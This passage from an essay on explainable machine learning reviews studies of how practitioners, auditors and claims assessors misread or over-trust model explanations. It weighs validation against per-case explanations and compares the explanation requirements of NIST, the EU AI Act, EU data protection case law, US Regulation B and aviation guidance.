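| Fault | Found by |
|---|---|
| For a tenth of high earners, the age was replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
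| Working hours were sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

The participants had 44 chances in total to find these faults and found them 11 times. They did much better on two questions about general pitfalls. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work well today, and eight recognized that they could not improve the model by looking at 20 of its mistakes. They knew what can go wrong with models but often failed to see it in the charts. On average, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

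The fault in the age data produced a visible spike in predicted income at 38. One participant noticed it and wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participant was using the additive model, whose curves are the model itself, so the explanation was fully correct in showing that the model treated 38-year-olds as likely high earners. The participant needed a reason to doubt that real incomes jump at that age.

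Nine of the 43 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey for *Position* avoided false explanations by using only models they could read. The spike at 38 shows that people who use such models can still miss a plainly visible fault. Every group in the experiment had a tool, so the experiment does not show whether the tools helped or hindered.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw these nonsensical charts were less confident that the model was reasonable but no less confident in the explanations, and few mentioned any suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready to use, and scrambling the charts made no significant difference to this rating. More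 experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

### More skill, less use

A later study suggests that skill changes the mistakes people make with explanations. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists, 12 of them more skilled and 11 less skilled, examine a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The less skilled group treated SHAP charts as the truth about the model and built stories around them. The more skilled group formed their own hypotheses first, skimmed the charts and often ignored them.

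People who ignore the charts can also miss real problems. Several experts noticed signs that the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers, but they blamed SHAP and trusted it even less. Only two recognized that the charts had revealed a problem in the data or the model. The novices scored slightly higher than the experts on ten questions about the model (80.9 per cent against 74.2), but in groups of this size the difference could easily be due to chance. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so people with decades of experience might behave differently.

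Scepticism also led some of the experts to better tests. One said that instead of looking at SHAP values, "I would just plot the age distribution". In Kaur's experiment, that plot would have shown an unexplained cluster of people aged exactly 38. Other research supports their scepticism. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners misused explanation tools or trusted them too much, and Nicolson and colleagues cite work in which explanations were ineffective at finding accidental patterns that a model had learned. The bank's engineer should therefore use explanations for ideas about what may be wrong, and test each idea on the data or the network.

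### Winning over the auditor

Few of these experiments involve auditors, although companies use explanations to persuade them. In an interview for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a man who had spent nearly ten years building models of customers said that explanations had won the trust of internal audit, including legal, compliance and fair-lending staff. That trust gave his team more freedom to choose which kinds of model to use and reduced the monitoring of its work.

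The auditors may have been right to relax if the explanations were good, but their trust is not evidence of that. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, explanations that hid a model's use of race and gender persuaded most of the law students who saw them to trust the model. To test whether explanations help auditors, researchers could give them ten loan networks, five of which secretly depend on age, and count how many of those five they identify with and without explanations.

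Persuasion was more successful at the car maker BMW, which sometimes pays part of the cost of a repair after the warranty has expired. A model suggests how much to pay, but the staff who assess these goodwill claims were reluctant to rely on a black box. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, asked staff what they wanted and built explanations from SHAP scores. They surveyed 23 people: 11 who used the model's suggestions, six who built the system and six who scrutinized it, such as managers and business specialists.

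The staff preferred the less complete explanation, a short text that ranked the features, over charts that also showed how much each feature counted. The median answer was "agree" to each of three statements: the explanation had increased their trust, they would follow the model's suggestion because of it, and it would help them finish faster. Staff also began to discuss whether the model was fair and whether earlier human decisions had been biased.

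The survey measured acceptance and expectations, not whether assessors understood the model or made better decisions. An explanation that makes assessors more willing to follow a suggestion helps only if the suggestion is right. BMW funded the study and employs two of its five authors. A separate technical check found the explanations faithful and stable, so the assessors' trust may well be justified. Haas and colleagues still warn of over-reliance and suggest monitoring the assessors' decisions for signs of it.

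### Validation or reasons

Given these results, some researchers argue that experts need well-tested models more than explained ones. Nicolson and colleagues quote the view that thorough validation, on data from the model's own institution and from others, more directly achieves what people hope to get from explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), which takes the opposite side, reports that critics call explanations added to a black box "fool's gold". These critics say the explanations rationalize an output instead of describing its cause, and that some methods produce reassuring pictures even for untrained models.

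Jabbour's trial supports the case for validation. The model that treated old age as a sign of pneumonia would have failed a simple test comparing its ratings with final diagnoses for patients under and over 80. Its maker would need to run this test only once. A doctor would have to spot the same fault from one patient's heatmap, during a busy shift, without other patients for comparison.

Validation helps much less when someone disputes a single output. If tests show that the loan network is right about 90 per cent of borrowers, the applicant still doesn't know whether she is among the other 10 per cent. If the bank tells her that it refused her because of a missed payment in March, she can prove from her bank statements that she paid. The loan officer could not have found this error, and testing the network would not have revealed it, because the network worked properly on a false entry.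 Doctors can contest an output in the same way. If a model rates pneumonia as likely because of a shadow on the lung, a surgeon may know that the shadow is a scar from an old operation.

If an explanation is meant to help a refused applicant get a loan, its reasons must be true of the model and include every input that was enough for a refusal by itself. Otherwise, she may correct her file and still not get the loan. A doctor who only wants to judge a diagnosis doesn't need an explanation that meets these conditions, since medical evidence for or against the diagnosis is useful wherever it comes from.

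Validation is therefore better at finding faults that form a pattern across many cases, and a bank or hospital that has not tested for these should do so before spending money on explanations. Explanations are better than validation when the reader has information about the case that the model lacks, as applicants usually do. The medical trials seldom tested this situation, because the doctors and the model mostly worked from the same images and notes.

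### What official rules require

Official rules on explanation are closer to the second view, since most of them are meant to let people question or understand an output. None of the rules below sets a numerical target for how correct or complete an explanation must be.

| Rule | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's four principles (United States, voluntary) | The explanation reflects the real reason for the output or the real process | Detail may vary with the audience, but the system should identify cases it was not designed for |
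| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The company that uses the system can interpret its output and use it properly | Instructions cover the system's accuracy, limits and known risks |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The explanation is clear and meaningful | It covers the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| EU data protection law, as interpreted in 2025 | It describes the procedure and principles actually applied | It is concise and intelligible, so a full formula is not enough |
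| US Regulation B, on credit | The reasons are factors that the lender actually considered or scored | It leaves out no principal reason |
| European aviation guidance | The explanation is valid and unambiguous | Detail suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise |

The principles that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2021 separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. Under the principle of knowledge limits, a system should answer only in conditions it was designed for and when its confidence is high enough. For the loan network, that could mean giving students no score if the bank trained it only on people with jobs.

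The EU AI Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 13 sets duties for the maker of such a system, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the company that used it to make a decision with serious effects on them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring. Article 86 covers only uses on the Act's high-risk list, so applicants probably cannot rely on it before that date either.

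Article 13 requires figures for the system's accuracy. A supplier could therefore report how often the loan network predicts repayment correctly without reporting how often its explanations match the network.

European applicants already have a right to an explanation under data protection law. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract of about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to know how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used the personal data to reach its result. Stating how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be, because the customer could not understand it. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the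 information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The judgment rules out the whole model as an explanation, although it is the only explanation certain to be both fully correct and fully complete. The judgment accepts something close to a counterfactual, which a bank can verify by running its network on the altered application. But a letter saying that the bank would have approved the applicant if she had missed no payments could satisfy the judgment without mentioning that her age also counted.

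Regulation B is stricter on that point. According to the official commentary, the principal reasons that a US lender gives for a refusal must be factors it actually used, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with credit. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. However, it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may also choose its own method of picking the principal reasons, so two lenders with identical networks could give the same applicant different reasons.

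The European Union Aviation Safety Agency goes furthest in distinguishing between readers. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning separates the explanations a pilot needs during a flight from those that engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need before or after it. A pilot with seconds to act may get a single line, while an investigator needs recorded data about what the system did. Applicants for approval must specify how much detail each user gets and when. They must also make sure that the explanation is valid, but the agency lets them decide how valid it must be.

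These rules require main elements, principal reasons or enough detail for a particular reader. They do not require a simple explanation with negligible error for a model of any complexity, which Rao considers impossible. This makes them achievable but hard to enforce, because a regulator who suspects that a bank's letters are wrong has no agreed error rate to judge them against. The bank has to choose its own error rate and defend both that rate and how it was measured.
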